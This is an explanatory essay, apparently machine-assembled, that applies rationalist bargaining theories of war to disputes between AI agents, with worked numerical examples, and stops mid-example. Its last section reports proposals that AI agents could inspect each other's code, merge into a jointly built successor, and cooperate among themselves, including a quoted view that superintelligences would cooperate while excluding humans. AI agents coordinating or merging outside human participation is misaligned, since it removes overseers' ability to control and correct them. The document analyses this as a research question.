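# What the rarity of war implies about conflict between AI agents

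## Why war between rational actors is a puzzle

War is organised fighting between states, or between armed groups inside one state. It kills people, costs money and often destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Since the mid-1990s political scientists have increasingly treated it as a bargaining failure, meaning that a dispute ends in a costly outcome even though there was a settlement that every party would have preferred. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this led scholars to stop asking what a state wanted badly enough to fight for and start asking why the two sides could not agree beforehand on roughly the terms that the fighting would produce.

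Older research mostly studied the wars that happened. When researchers also counted the pairs of states that could have fought but did not, they found that war was rare and that most pairs never fought, including some with real conflicts of interest.

These findings bear on conflict between AI agents, which are software systems that act towards goals with little supervision. Some of these agents may one day have disputes with one another over things that matter, and the theory of war offers one way to think about how often they would fail to settle them. Political scientists built that theory for states, so the discussion starts with states.

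### The bargaining range

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its standard form. Two states, A and B, dispute something they can divide in any proportion, such as territory. A's share is x, a number from 0 to 1. If the states fight, A takes everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both above zero and in the same units as the stake. A therefore expects p − c_A from a war, and B expects 1 − p − c_B.

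A prefers any share x above p − c_A to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − c_B, which means any x below p + c_B. So both prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B, called the bargaining range, to fighting. The width of this range is c_A + c_B (less any part below 0 or above 1), so it cannot be empty as long as war costs something.

Fearon illustrates this with two players who can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. If they don't agree, they can go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 30 dollars to each player (half of 100, minus 20). Neither should accept less than that, but any split from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31 is better for both than fighting.

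Changing the odds shifts the range of acceptable deals but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 70 percent, war is worth 50 dollars to A and 10 to B, so the acceptable deals now give A between 50 and 90 dollars. As Lake and Wan put it, power affects who gains more from a settlement, not how likely war is.

The cost terms measure the cost of war relative to what is at stake. Two states with little to win from each other therefore have high costs in this sense even if a war would do them little damage, and this alone explains a good deal of the peace between states.

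### Why a profitable war is still a puzzle

Two rational actors may both expect to gain from a war, but that doesn't explain why they fight it. *Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005), a set of lecture notes, gives an example in which A and B dispute territory worth 10 billion dollars. A has a 65 percent chance of winning and would spend 2 billion on the war, while B would spend 1 billion. A's expected return from fighting is 4.5 billion and B's is 2.5 billion, so both sides expect to gain.

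They should still not fight. The territory is worth 10 billion, but their returns from war total only 7 billion because fighting would use up the other 3 billion. If they make a peaceful deal and split that 3 billion evenly, A gets 6 billion and B gets 4 billion, which is 1.5 billion more for each than war would bring.

War can be better for both sides than giving in, but it is worse for both than the best available deal. Fearon says that war is always inefficient *ex post*, or after the fact, because both sides would have been better off with the same result minus the losses. Both know this before they start. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), calls this the inefficiency puzzle: why would rational actors ever fight, given that fighting leaves less to divide?

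The most familiar explanation of war in international relations is anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states to enforce the law. Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most associated with the idea, wrote that war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it. Fearon agrees that anarchy lets states use force, but argues that it does not by itself explain why two states would fight rather than reach a less destructive agreement. He makes a similar complaint about the usual account of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still can. The rising power does not want to be attacked while it is weak, and the account leaves unexplained why it does not offer enough concessions to prevent the attack.

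### Secrets, and reasons to lie about them

One good answer is that the two sides lack information about each other. If each player in the 100-dollar example is certain of winning, each values war at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars gives both of them 80. Optimism on both sides can therefore keep them from seeing that a bargaining range exists.

Fearon asks how rational actors could end up with such beliefs. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If two sides' estimates differ, one of them must have private information about its own strength or willingness to fight. But then we need to explain why they don't share what they know, since doing so would reveal the deals that both prefer to war.

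States do not pool their private information because each also wants a better deal. A state that seems stronger or more determined than it is gets better terms, so it has a reason to bluff and its rival has a reason to doubt it. Some secrets also lose their value when shared. A state that reveals its war plan to prove it would win may no longer win, because its rival can prepare for the plan.

Fearon proves a version of this in a game where B can announce anything it likes about its resolve before A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand. If some announcement led A to make a milder demand, B would make that announcement whatever its true resolve, so A learns nothing useful. As long as A does not choose at random among demands, it makes the same demand as if B had stayed silent, and the risk of war does not change.

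Slantchev gives a numerical example of A's choice. The stakes are still 10 billion dollars and A still has a 65 percent chance of winning, but A is unsure what a war would cost B. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the cost is 1 billion, in which case B will fight unless it gets at least 2.5 billion. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the cost is 4 billion, in which case war is worth less than nothing to B and B will accept any terms. A can offer 2.5 billion, keep 7.5 billion and be sure of peace. If it demands everything instead, it has a 70 percent chance of getting 10 billion and a 30 percent chance of a war worth 4.5 billion to it, for an average of 8.35 billion. So a rational A demands everything, knowingly accepting a 30 percent chance of a war that a better offer would have avoided.

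Slantchev's example helps with an objection in *The puzzle of war*, an explainer by the blogger Linch on the Effective Altruism Forum. A game theorist told Linch that secrets and lies may not be enough to explain war, since economists have shown that rational actors who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about the odds. This is a problem for explanations in which both sides go to war sure of victory. It is much less of a problem for Slantchev's example, where A and B agree on the odds of winning and A is uncertain only about how much a war would hurt B.

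Words alone are unconvincing because a bluffer can say them too, but a state can convince others by taking actions that a bluffer would rather not take. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public promises that a leader would suffer for breaking. The actions that best meet this condition tend to raise the danger of war. Fighting can itself be a signal. A small nation may fight a losing war against a large one to deter others from trying to subdue it.

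If secrets cause a war, fighting should also end it, because each side learns how strong the other is. In Slantchev's version, a battle costs a strong B 0.1 billion dollars and a weak B 0.5 billion. After five battles, a weak B would have spent the whole 2.5 billion it hoped to gain by posing as strong. Only a strong B is willing to fight that long, so A then has reason to make a better offer. Slantchev notes that the median war between states lasted under six months, which fits the idea that armies learn quickly. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. It is hard to believe that the fighters needed a decade to learn each other's strength, and both Slantchev and Powell conclude that something else must keep such wars going.

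### Promises that nobody can enforce

The other good answer is the commitment problem, in which a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them would later have reason to break it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets. Anarchy matters here because nothing outside the two states can hold them to their word, and in some situations that prevents a deal.

Preventive war is the clearest case, and Slantchev again gives the arithmetic. A territory yields 10 billion dollars now and another 10 billion in ten years. A has a 75 percent chance of winning a war today, but B is growing faster, and in ten years A's chance will be only 25 percent. War costs each side 1 billion. If A attacks now, it can expect 75 percent of 20 billion, minus the 1 billion cost of war, or 14 billion. If B instead tries to buy peace by handing over the entire territory today, A gets 10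 billion now. But in ten years B will be strong enough to insist on at least 6.5 billion, leaving A at most 3.5 billion. The best peace B can credibly offer is therefore worth 13.5 billion to A, which is less than A expects from war, so A attacks.

Both sides would gain from a deal in which B takes its smaller share later and sticks to it, because war today would return them 14 and 4 billion, or 18 billion out of a total of 20. But B has no way to make that promise binding. Fearon points out that the declining state in this story fears the peace it will have to accept, not a future attack. He adds that the rising state may have a reason to give away some of its new strength, if it can transfer that strength. He sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation," under which a state that gained land was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

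A large advantage to striking first creates the same kind of problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if B does. A will keep the peace only if its share exceeds p_f − c_A, and B will keep it only if A's share is below p_s + c_B. When p_f − p_s is larger than the two costs combined, no division satisfies both conditions. In the 100-dollar game, suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times out of four. Each player could then expect 55 dollars from a surprise attack, and no split of 100 dollars gives both players that much. Some deals would still be better for both than war, since only one player can go first, but neither can trust the other to honour them. Fearon doubts that leaders often reason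 in this extreme way. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer deals that would hold.

Some stakes are themselves sources of power. Whoever holds the Golan Heights, a plateau between Israel and Syria, fights from a better position, so a side that concedes ground there is weaker in the next round of bargaining. A state might be willing to give up a little if it could be sure that the other side would stop there. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that if each small concession changes the military balance only a little, the states can keep adjusting the terms and never fight. The danger of war arises when giving up a single ridge, river or pass tips the balance all at once.

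Powell argues that the same mechanism lies behind the rising rival, the first strike and the strategic ridge. Each involves a power shift, an expected change in the two sides' chances of winning a fight. A rising rival's chances improve over time. With a first-strike advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives the other side the chance to strike first, and with a strategic ridge, the concession itself shifts the balance. If the shift is large and fast enough, the side about to gain power cannot credibly promise enough to make the other side wait.

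### Stakes that nobody can split

Everything so far assumes that the states can divide the prize. Sometimes the stake seems impossible to split, as with a throne or a holy site, and political scientists call this issue indivisibility. Slantchev changes his example so that the territory's value lies in an oil well worth 8 billion dollars and a river worth 2 billion. B needs at least 2.5 billion to prefer peace, and A could expect 4.5 billion from a war. Neither would accept the river alone, so no way of allocating the two keeps the peace.

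The obvious remedy is money. If A takes the oil and gives B the river plus 1 billion in cash, A has 7 billion and B has 3, and neither wants to fight. Because such payments are possible, Fearon is sceptical of indivisibility as an explanation for war. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to share out construction contracts. Fearon concedes that such schemes are often unworkable, and nobody proposed in 1870 that two princes should alternate on the Spanish throne. But he attributes this more to domestic politics and convention than to the nature of thrones. Slantchev adds that a claim of indivisibility can be a tactic, since a leader who swears that a city can never be shared may win all of it if the other side backs down.

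In 2006 Powell went further and argued that indivisibility does not explain war even when the stake cannot be split. A war over such a prize is already a kind of lottery, in which A wins with probability p, B wins with probability 1 − p, and a fraction d of the prize's value is destroyed. A's expected return is p(1 − d). If the two states instead agree to draw lots with the same odds, A's expected return is p and B's is 1 − p, so both are better off because nothing is destroyed. In Slantchev's example, an agreed draw that gives A the whole territory 65 percent of the time is worth 6.5 billion dollars to A and 3.5 billion to B, compared with 4.5 billion and 2.5 billion from a war.

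If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a war would still be worth 2.5 billion to it, assuming that the odds on the battlefield have not changed. B would therefore do better to break the agreement and fight. A knows this in advance, so the draw never takes place. Powell compares the situation to binding arbitration in a contract dispute. The parties prefer arbitration to a lawsuit because it is cheaper, but it is useless if the loser can go to court anyway. He shows that an indivisible stake leads to war only when the states cannot bind themselves to an agreement, so the problem is one of commitment.

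Some scholars still give indivisibility a larger role, especially in disputes over sacred places, where the claim that a site cannot be shared seems to harden over time. Powell replies that states may well bargain harder over such places, and that this is worth studying, but that a lottery for the site would still do less damage than war. His argument about why states fail to reach a settlement seems right, but it offers little reassurance in practice, since governments almost never offer to settle such disputes by lottery.

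### What the model takes for granted

The result that a better deal always exists rests on several assumptions, three of which Fearon names. First, there is one true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it. Second, the states do not like gambling, so they would take half of the prize over an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the prize is divisible. Powell's lottery removes the need for the last two, because an agreed draw can award the whole prize to one side and gives a gambler the same risk as a war, without the losses.

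The model also treats each state as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker that bears the consequences of its own choices. Real leaders can start wars that other people die in. Fearon considers this problem very important in practice but leaves it out on purpose, because wars between rational, unitary states are the hardest to explain. For the same reason, he assumes that nobody enjoys war. The theory doesn't cover a state that wants glory or revenge for its own sake and wouldn't value what it gained by negotiating.

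Peace is also free in the model, but in reality it is often expensive. Powell shows that if two states must keep spending heavily to deter each other, at least one of them may prefer a single costly war that removes the threat. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". This can happen even if neither state has secrets and the balance of power isn't shifting.

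According to Lake and Wan, the main dispute about the whole approach is still how rational leaders are. If secrets about military strength often caused wars, diplomatic records should show leaders concluding from a rival's refusal to back down that it is stronger than they had thought. Fearon himself writes that he knows of no clear case of this, though leaders often revise their views of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggests that where leaders disagree about strength, the limits of human reasoning may matter more than military secrets.

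### From causes to frequencies

None of this shows how many disputes end in war. Fearon acknowledges this limit of his own account. Anarchy, secrets and reasons to lie are always present in international politics, so they cannot explain why one crisis ends in a treaty and the next in an invasion. Explaining that requires details of the case, such as how fast power is shifting and how much a war would cost. Lake and Wan also point out that if a war happens because one side did not know what the other knew, outside observers did not know it either and could not have predicted the war.

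Observers can count how often war has happened in a set of past cases and use that frequency, called a base rate, as a first estimate for a new case. The base rate depends heavily on which set of cases, or reference class, they choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers follow 100 pairs of states for ten years. That gives them 1,000 dyad-years, where a dyad-year is one pair of states observed for one year. If 20 of the pairs have one serious dispute each, and one of those disputes becomes a war, then war broke out in one of 1,000 dyad-years and in one of 20 serious disputes. The second rate is fifty times the first.

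There is no record of wars between AI agents, so a first estimate of how often they would happen has to rely on a reference class of other actors. War between states is the natural candidate because it is rare, its causes are fairly well understood, and people have recorded it for a long time. Whether we can learn anything about AI agents from its rarity depends on how much they would also struggle with secrets worth lying about and promises nobody can enforce, and on which human disputes theirs would resemble.

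## How often the theory says bargaining should fail

In the bargaining model, how often bargaining fails depends on three quantities the model doesn't set: how much war costs relative to the stake, how little the two sides know about each other, and how fast the balance of power shifts. Depending on their values, the risk of war in a dispute can range from zero to more than one in three, so the model doesn't by itself predict that wars will be rare.

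### A single demand

In an appendix, Fearon works out a general form of the gamble in Slantchev's example, where A makes one demand without knowing what a war would cost B. Both sides know A's chance of winning, p. Suppose that a war would cost A 0.1 of the stake, and that A thinks B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum C. (Fearon's proof allows many other beliefs, but this one keeps the arithmetic easy.)

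If A demands exactly p, B accepts whatever its cost, because war would give B 1 − p minus that cost. Let s be the extra share that A asks for on top of p. B fights if its cost is below s, which has a probability of s/C. A gets p + s if B accepts and expects p − 0.1 if B fights, so its average return is

(1 − s/C)(p + s) + (s/C)(p − 0.1) = p + s − s(s + 0.1)/C.

This is largest when s = (C − 0.1)/2, as long as C is above 0.1. B then fights with probability s/C, so the risk of war is (1 − 0.1/C)/2. If C is 0.1 or less, A does best to ask for nothing extra, and there is no war.

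To see why, suppose A starts from the safe demand and asks for one more hundredth of the stake. A gains 0.01 if B accepts. When C is 0.4, the extra demand adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of a war in which A loses 0.1. That is an average loss of 0.0025, so A does better by asking for more. When C is 0.1, it adds 10 points of risk, and the average loss of 0.01 cancels the gain.

The table shows A's best demand and the resulting risk when each side has an even chance of winning.

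| Highest possible cost to B (C) | A's best demand | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5125 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 45% |

At C = 0.4, A runs a 37.5 percent risk of war to raise its average return from 0.50 to about 0.56. At C = 0.1, it runs no risk, although it still doesn't know B's cost. So even when A can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand, private information can cause war only if A's uncertainty about B's cost is large enough relative to what A would lose by fighting.

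Raising C in this example makes A less certain about B's cost and also raises B's average cost. To separate these effects, suppose A knows that war would cost B at least some minimum amount. The same calculation then gives a risk of (1 − K/W)/2, where W is the width of the range in which B's cost could lie and K is A's cost plus B's minimum cost. If B's cost lies between 0.1 and 0.4 instead of between 0 and 0.4, W is 0.3, K is 0.2 and the risk falls from 37.5 percent to about 17 percent. The risk is zero when K is at least W.

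The risk A runs depends only on the ratio of K to W, so it would stay the same if war became twice as destructive and the range of uncertainty also doubled. We therefore can't infer from the destructiveness of war alone that rational actors will rarely fight.

These are also risks per dispute, and only for disputes in which A can make a demand. The model doesn't determine how many such disputes arise, which we would also need to know to calculate a rate per dyad-year.

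### Other ways of bargaining

Real negotiators can make counteroffers, stall, call in a mediator or walk out. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay point out that a crisis has no natural set of rules, and that small changes to a model's rules can overturn its conclusions. In some models, for example, war becomes avoidable once a state can attack in the same round it makes a proposal. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay therefore looked for results that hold under any procedure in which either side can always reject a settlement and fight.

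They rely on a theorem called the revelation principle. For any bargaining procedure that each side plays as well as it can, there is a simpler procedure with the same outcome, in which each side just reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So to show that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, it is enough to show that no procedure of this simpler kind can.

Suppose first that the sides are uncertain only about each other's costs, as in the example above. Fey and Ramsay show that peace is then always possible under some procedure. An arbitrator could offer A a share equal to its known chance of winning, p, and give B the rest. Each side would expect the same share from a war, minus the cost of fighting, so both accept, however uncertain they are about each other's costs.

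With C = 0.4 and even odds, this arbitrator would eliminate the 37.5 percent risk of war. But A would get 0.50 instead of an average of about 0.56, so it would rather make its demand if it could. The risk of war therefore depends partly on whether A has to accept the arbitrator's rules.

Guaranteed peace also puts the side more willing to fight at a disadvantage, because its resolve can win it better terms only if bargaining might fail. Fey and Ramsay show that if a procedure never leads to war, a state that hardly minds fighting must expect the same terms as one that dreads it. Otherwise the state that dreads war would copy the other's behaviour to get its better terms, since doing so would carry no risk of war.

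Peace is harder to guarantee when the uncertainty is about military strength. Suppose the strongest possible A expects to beat B 65 percent of the time, without knowing how strong B is, and the strongest possible B expects the same against A. Each would lose 0.1 by fighting, so each needs at least 0.55 to prefer peace. A procedure that always avoids war can't give weaker versions of A or B less than this, because they would pose as the strongest. Both sides would therefore always need at least 0.55, a total of 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide.

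Under Fey and Ramsay's general condition, no procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' combined cost of war is below a threshold. The threshold is the strongest A's expected chance of winning plus the strongest B's, minus 1. Here it is 0.65 + 0.65 − 1 = 0.3, while the combined cost is 0.2. If the combined cost were 0.3 or more, some procedure would guarantee peace. An outside power could also make peace certain by adding 0.1 of the stake to what the two sides divide. But when the cost of war is low, the subsidy needed can approach the value of the whole stake.

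Even below the threshold, the theorem shows only that peace cannot be certain. It doesn't give the probability of war, which could be one in a thousand or one in two, and a better bargaining procedure may reduce it a great deal.

The effect of the bargaining procedure is clearest when only one side is uncertain. Fey and Ramsay take an example from a 2003 model by the political scientist William Reed, in which B knows A's chance of winning and A knows only the range of possible values. Suppose the range is 0.4 to 0.6, with every value equally likely. If A makes a single demand, peace is certain only when the combined cost of war is at least 0.2, but under the best procedure 0.1 is enough.

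Now suppose war costs A 0.1 and B 0.05, for a total of 0.15. A's best single demand is 0.5, which B rejects a quarter of the time, leading to war. Both sides would always accept a fixed split that gave A between 0.40 and 0.45. A makes the risky demand anyway because it raises A's average return from 0.45 to about 0.456, a gain of less than a hundredth of the stake.

Who makes the offer can matter as well. In *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021), one side pays the other to avoid a conflict that works like an auction in which both bidders pay their bids, win or lose. If the payer proposes the sum, many payments could keep the peace, but none is robust, because the payer is always tempted to offer slightly less. If the other side requests the payment, the only amount that can support a robust peace is the lowest value the prize could have for the payer.

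A mediator can't get around these limits. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) considers leaders whose own gains from war or peace may differ from their citizens'. In that setting, if no set of proposals from a mediator gives both sides reason to be honest and is sure to prevent war, no other form of bargaining is sure to prevent it either.

### Does a higher cost of war always mean fewer wars?

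Fey and Ramsay show that when the uncertainty is about costs, a state is never more likely to end up fighting if its cost of war is higher. This result holds under every procedure whose only possible outcomes are war and a settlement, so it would seem to justify using high costs to predict peace.

But states also have options between war and peace, such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for rebels. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, include such options and find that a state with a higher private payoff from war may be less likely to fight one. The usual relationship can reverse when states have less destructive ways to hurt an opponent. A count of wars would also miss these other forms of conflict, which, like war, waste resources that a settlement would have saved.

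To predict whether bargaining will fail, an observer would need to know what the parties are hiding as well as how much. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (Bils and Spaniel, 2017) studies disputes over a policy in which one side doesn't know which policy the other wants. War may be unavoidable in this model, but talk alone can bring peace. Talk can't do that in Fearon's model, because B wants A to demand less whatever B is hiding.

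### How large a power shift has to be

If secrets were the only cause of war, a fully informed state would always buy off a dissatisfied rival, however large the concession. Powell thinks this is a strange account of the Second World War. Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, but this made it more willing to fight him. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler's demands in the east. So even if we accurately estimate how much two sides know about each other, we may not be able to predict how likely they are to fight.

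Powell's own explanation is the commitment problem, and his model lets us calculate how large a power shift has to be before it causes a war. The rising state, A, has a chance p of winning a war now and p + D in the next period, where D is the power shift. A war destroys a share d of everything the two sides could ever divide. Suppose both sides are so patient that any one period hardly matters compared with the whole future.

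If B fights now, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, A will be able to expect (p + D)(1 − d) from a war in the next period and will not accept less than that from then on. The most B can hope for by waiting is therefore 1 − (p + D)(1 − d). A could hand over the entire prize in the current period, but for patient actors one period's prize is negligible. So B fights if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + D)(1 − d).

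Multiplying out and cancelling p(1 − d) from both sides leaves

D(1 − d) > d.

The left side is how much the shift adds to what A can get by fighting, and the right side is what both sides together would save by avoiding war. Powell's general condition has the same form. Bargaining is bound to fail if the weaker side's gain in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus from agreeing. A's starting strength does not appear in the condition, so a state rising from 10 to 40 percent creates the same danger as one rising from 50 to 80.

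If war destroys a fifth of the total, the shift has to exceed 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points, for bargaining to fail. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 70 percent. B expects 0.48 of the total from fighting now and at most 0.44 from waiting, so it fights. If A's chance will rise only to 60 percent, waiting could give B up to 0.52, so a peaceful deal is possible.

The threshold rises quickly as war becomes more destructive. It is about 11 points if war destroys a tenth of the total and about 43 points if it destroys three tenths. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points. In this model, war never happens below the threshold and always happens above it. A record of peace therefore doesn't rule out war over the next shift, even one of the same size, if war has become less destructive. Two states could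 live through several 20-point shifts in peace when war would destroy a fifth of the total, then fight over the next one because new weapons had cut the destruction to 15 percent, which lowers the threshold to about 18 points.

Slower shifts are less dangerous because the rising side can hand over more while it is still weak. The calculation above assumed that the time before the shift was too short to matter. Suppose instead that this time accounts for a tenth of the total value at stake and that A starts with a 40 percent chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the value, bargaining fails only if the shift exceeds about 32 points. If the time before the shift accounts for a fifth of the total value, the threshold is about 41 points.

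Powell derives a similar condition for first strikes. Patient states can't keep the peace if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when B strikes first by more than d/(1 − d), which is again 25 points if war destroys a fifth. A ridge or river that gives its holder a military advantage also has to change the chance of winning by at least this much before it can guarantee a war.

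All of these thresholds depend on how war is assumed to do its damage. In Fearon's version of the rising-rival problem, each side loses a fixed amount once, while the prize provides benefits indefinitely. For very patient states the one-time loss becomes negligible, so even a tiny expected decline is enough reason to attack. In Powell's version the loss is permanent and proportional, so it still matters to patient states, and small shifts don't lead to war. Powell's assumption seems closer to a war that wrecks cities and farmland, and Fearon's to one that mainly uses up soldiers and supplies. The same 5-point shift can therefore lead to war in Fearon's version but not in Powell's.

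Powell also shows that a shift of power inside a state can cause a war. Suppose the ruling faction has an even chance of staying in power after a peaceful settlement, and whichever faction is in power must give the other at least 20 percent of whatever the state has. Suppose also that the state has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. The ruling faction then prefers war to any deal the enemy would accept if victory would raise its chance of staying in power above about 92 percent. If the faction in power could keep everything, 75 percent would be enough. The rate of war therefore also depends on who makes the decision and what they personally stand to gain, so it can't be predicted from the states' military strength and costs alone.

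### What a low rate of war could mean

Suppose one dispute in ten ends in war. The single-demand model predicts this rate if war costs A 0.1 and B's cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.125, so that A knows B's position fairly well. It predicts the same rate if war costs A 0.32 and B's cost could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so that A knows much less but has far more to lose from war. We can't tell from the war rate alone which case we are in, but the difference matters when conditions change. If A's cost in the second case fell to 0.1, the rate would rise from 10 to 37.5 percent.

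The rate could also be low because power rarely shifts far or fast enough to cross Powell's threshold. In that case, we could infer little from a peaceful record about what would happen if a shift did cross it.

The rarity of war between states is therefore evidence about the uncertainty, losses from fighting and power shifts that states have faced, and it applies to AI agents only if they face similar conditions. In the models above, two agents would fight less often than states if they knew more about each other, and more often if they lost little by fighting, other things being equal.

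## The view that capable AI agents would almost always settle

In the bargaining models, rational actors fight mainly because one side hides something or because a side can't be held to its promises. Some writers on advanced AI expect software agents to overcome both problems. An agent could let another agent read its code, and two agents could jointly build a third while watching each other. States can do neither. If capable agents really had these abilities, bargaining between them should fail far less often than disputes between states end in war.

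### Merging instead of bargaining

The programmer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for haggling and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs, but for as long as the new company exists, they have to spend money getting its managers and employees to serve the company rather than themselves.

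Two AI agents would have the same choice, and Dai argued that merging might suit them much better. They could build a third agent whose goal is a weighted average of their utility functions, which score outcomes by how much each agent wants them. They would then give the new agent all their information and assets. Because it would have no interests of its own, they would only need to check, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed mix. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing agent runs.

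A merger would remove the commitment problem. In Slantchev's example of a rising rival, war would give A $14 billion and B $4 billion of a $20 billion total, and B can't credibly promise A enough to prevent it. If both sides handed everything today to a successor that gives A $15 billion and B $5 billion, each would do better than in a war. B could not break the deal in ten years, because no separate B would exist to grow stronger.

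The handover could still go wrong if one agent kept its assets after the other had given up its own. To prevent this, the agents could build the successor somewhere both can watch and transfer their assets in small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping partway. Small steps help for the same reason they do in Powell's strategic ridge example.

Dai suggested that a society of AI agents might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Agents that can't merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a combined goal, as long as a trusted third party could check the result. That process might stop when two groups are left, since no third party would remain.

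Dai later argued that agents could negotiate a compromise and build a successor that follows it even if they had no explicit utility function. He also expected competition to favour agents that are good at this, because designers can explore many more kinds of minds than biological evolution has. Critics replied that an agent may do even better by benefiting from others' cooperation without cooperating itself, and that a program able to copy itself anywhere could break an agreement and hide more easily than a person can. Dai meant only cooperation that comes with some way of making it mutual, which answers the first objection. The second is stronger, because a merger works only if the original agents leave nothing behind.

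### Goals that resist averaging

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), written two months after Dai's first proposal, describes two agents that would refuse to merge in this way. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. Each counts its goal as met only if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes its item, so they can't both succeed. They could easily both fail, either by ruining each other in a war or by splitting the universe evenly.

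Suppose a successor using everything the two agents own would have a 90 percent chance of reaching the paperclip goal if it pursued that, or an 89 percent chance of reaching the staple goal if it pursued that instead. If it gives the goals equal weight, it will always pursue paperclips. The staple agent can foresee this and will turn the merger down.

Both agents might agree to toss a coin and have a successor pursue only the winner's goal, which gives each about a 45 percent chance of success. But a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two goals would never toss the coin, because an even mix of 90 and 89 percent is worse than a sure 90. Adjusting the weights until the goals balance doesn't help much, since any small change in circumstances would upset the balance. For the deal to work, the successor has to honour the coin toss, which standard decision theory counts as irrational.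 Dai concluded that the theory describes how individuals should decide, and that AI agents acting for groups may need a broader one.

The coin toss is Powell's lottery for an indivisible stake. Here, though, the successor controls all the assets and carries out the result, so the loser has no means left to fight.

Differences in belief can also block a merger. In Dai's second example, two agents find a locked safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each of them. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units. Each agent is 90 percent sure of its own guess, and the guesses differ. On its own, each agent expects 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it tries. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance of being right, expect 1.35 units from trying it, and leave the safe alone. Both agents therefore prefer to stay separate. A possible fix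 is a successor that uses each agent's own beliefs when deciding what to do for that agent.

The agents also have to agree on the weights, which depend on what each could get by fighting. An agent that could destroy half of what the other values can insist on a larger weight, so each agent has a reason to build weapons before it negotiates. A merger could therefore prevent the war without preventing the arms race. Supporters of the idea reply that rational agents would foresee the arms race too and merge before it began, but they could do this only if they met early enough.

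### Settling on the result of a war without fighting it

If agents can predict how a war would end, they can divide the stake accordingly and avoid the losses of fighting, without having to merge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, expects something like this. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), he thinks artificial general intelligences (AGIs) would reach agreements that minimize conflict and leave each with at least as much as it could have won by fighting. Ideally, they would read each other's code, negotiate how much control over the future each one gets, and adopt a shared utility function.

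The online discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* quotes Yudkowsky as writing that a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences has a "natural and obvious equilibrium" in which the 20 cooperate with each other. He adds that humans could not take part because they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems. The discussion also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who finds it quite implausible that all AGIs would naturally merge into a single system.

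Agents could also draw lots, as in Powell's lottery, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war. This works only if both sides can bind themselves to the result. Otherwise, if A had a 90 percent chance of conquering B, A would attack anyway after losing the draw, and B's chance of ending up conquered would rise from 90 to 99 percent.

Agents that can make binding commitments have other substitutes for war. They could simulate the war, or fight a small one over 1 percent of the territory and let the winner take the rest. If war destroys a fifth of whatever the two sides fight over, the small war would destroy 0.2 percent of the total. The agents would have to limit the forces each may bring, or each would commit all its forces to the small war. A simulation doesn't have this problem, but its result is only as accurate as the information both sides provide,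 and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

### Why strong agents would show their strength

Fearon showed that B gains nothing by merely announcing its resolve. But if B can prove how strong it is, and a weak B can't forge the proof, then a strong B has a reason to offer it, which puts pressure on every other type of B to disclose its strength too. This argument is known as unravelling, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, lists it among the reasons agents might reveal their private information.

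Suppose that B's chance of winning a war is 30, 40, 50 or 60 percent, and A thinks all four are equally likely. War would cost each side 0.1 of the stake, and A always offers B a share equal to its best estimate of B's chance. If B can't prove its chance of winning, A's estimate is 45 percent, so it offers 0.45. A B with a 60 percent chance expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so it fights. In the other three cases B expects at most 0.4 and accepts the offer, so the risk of war is one in four.

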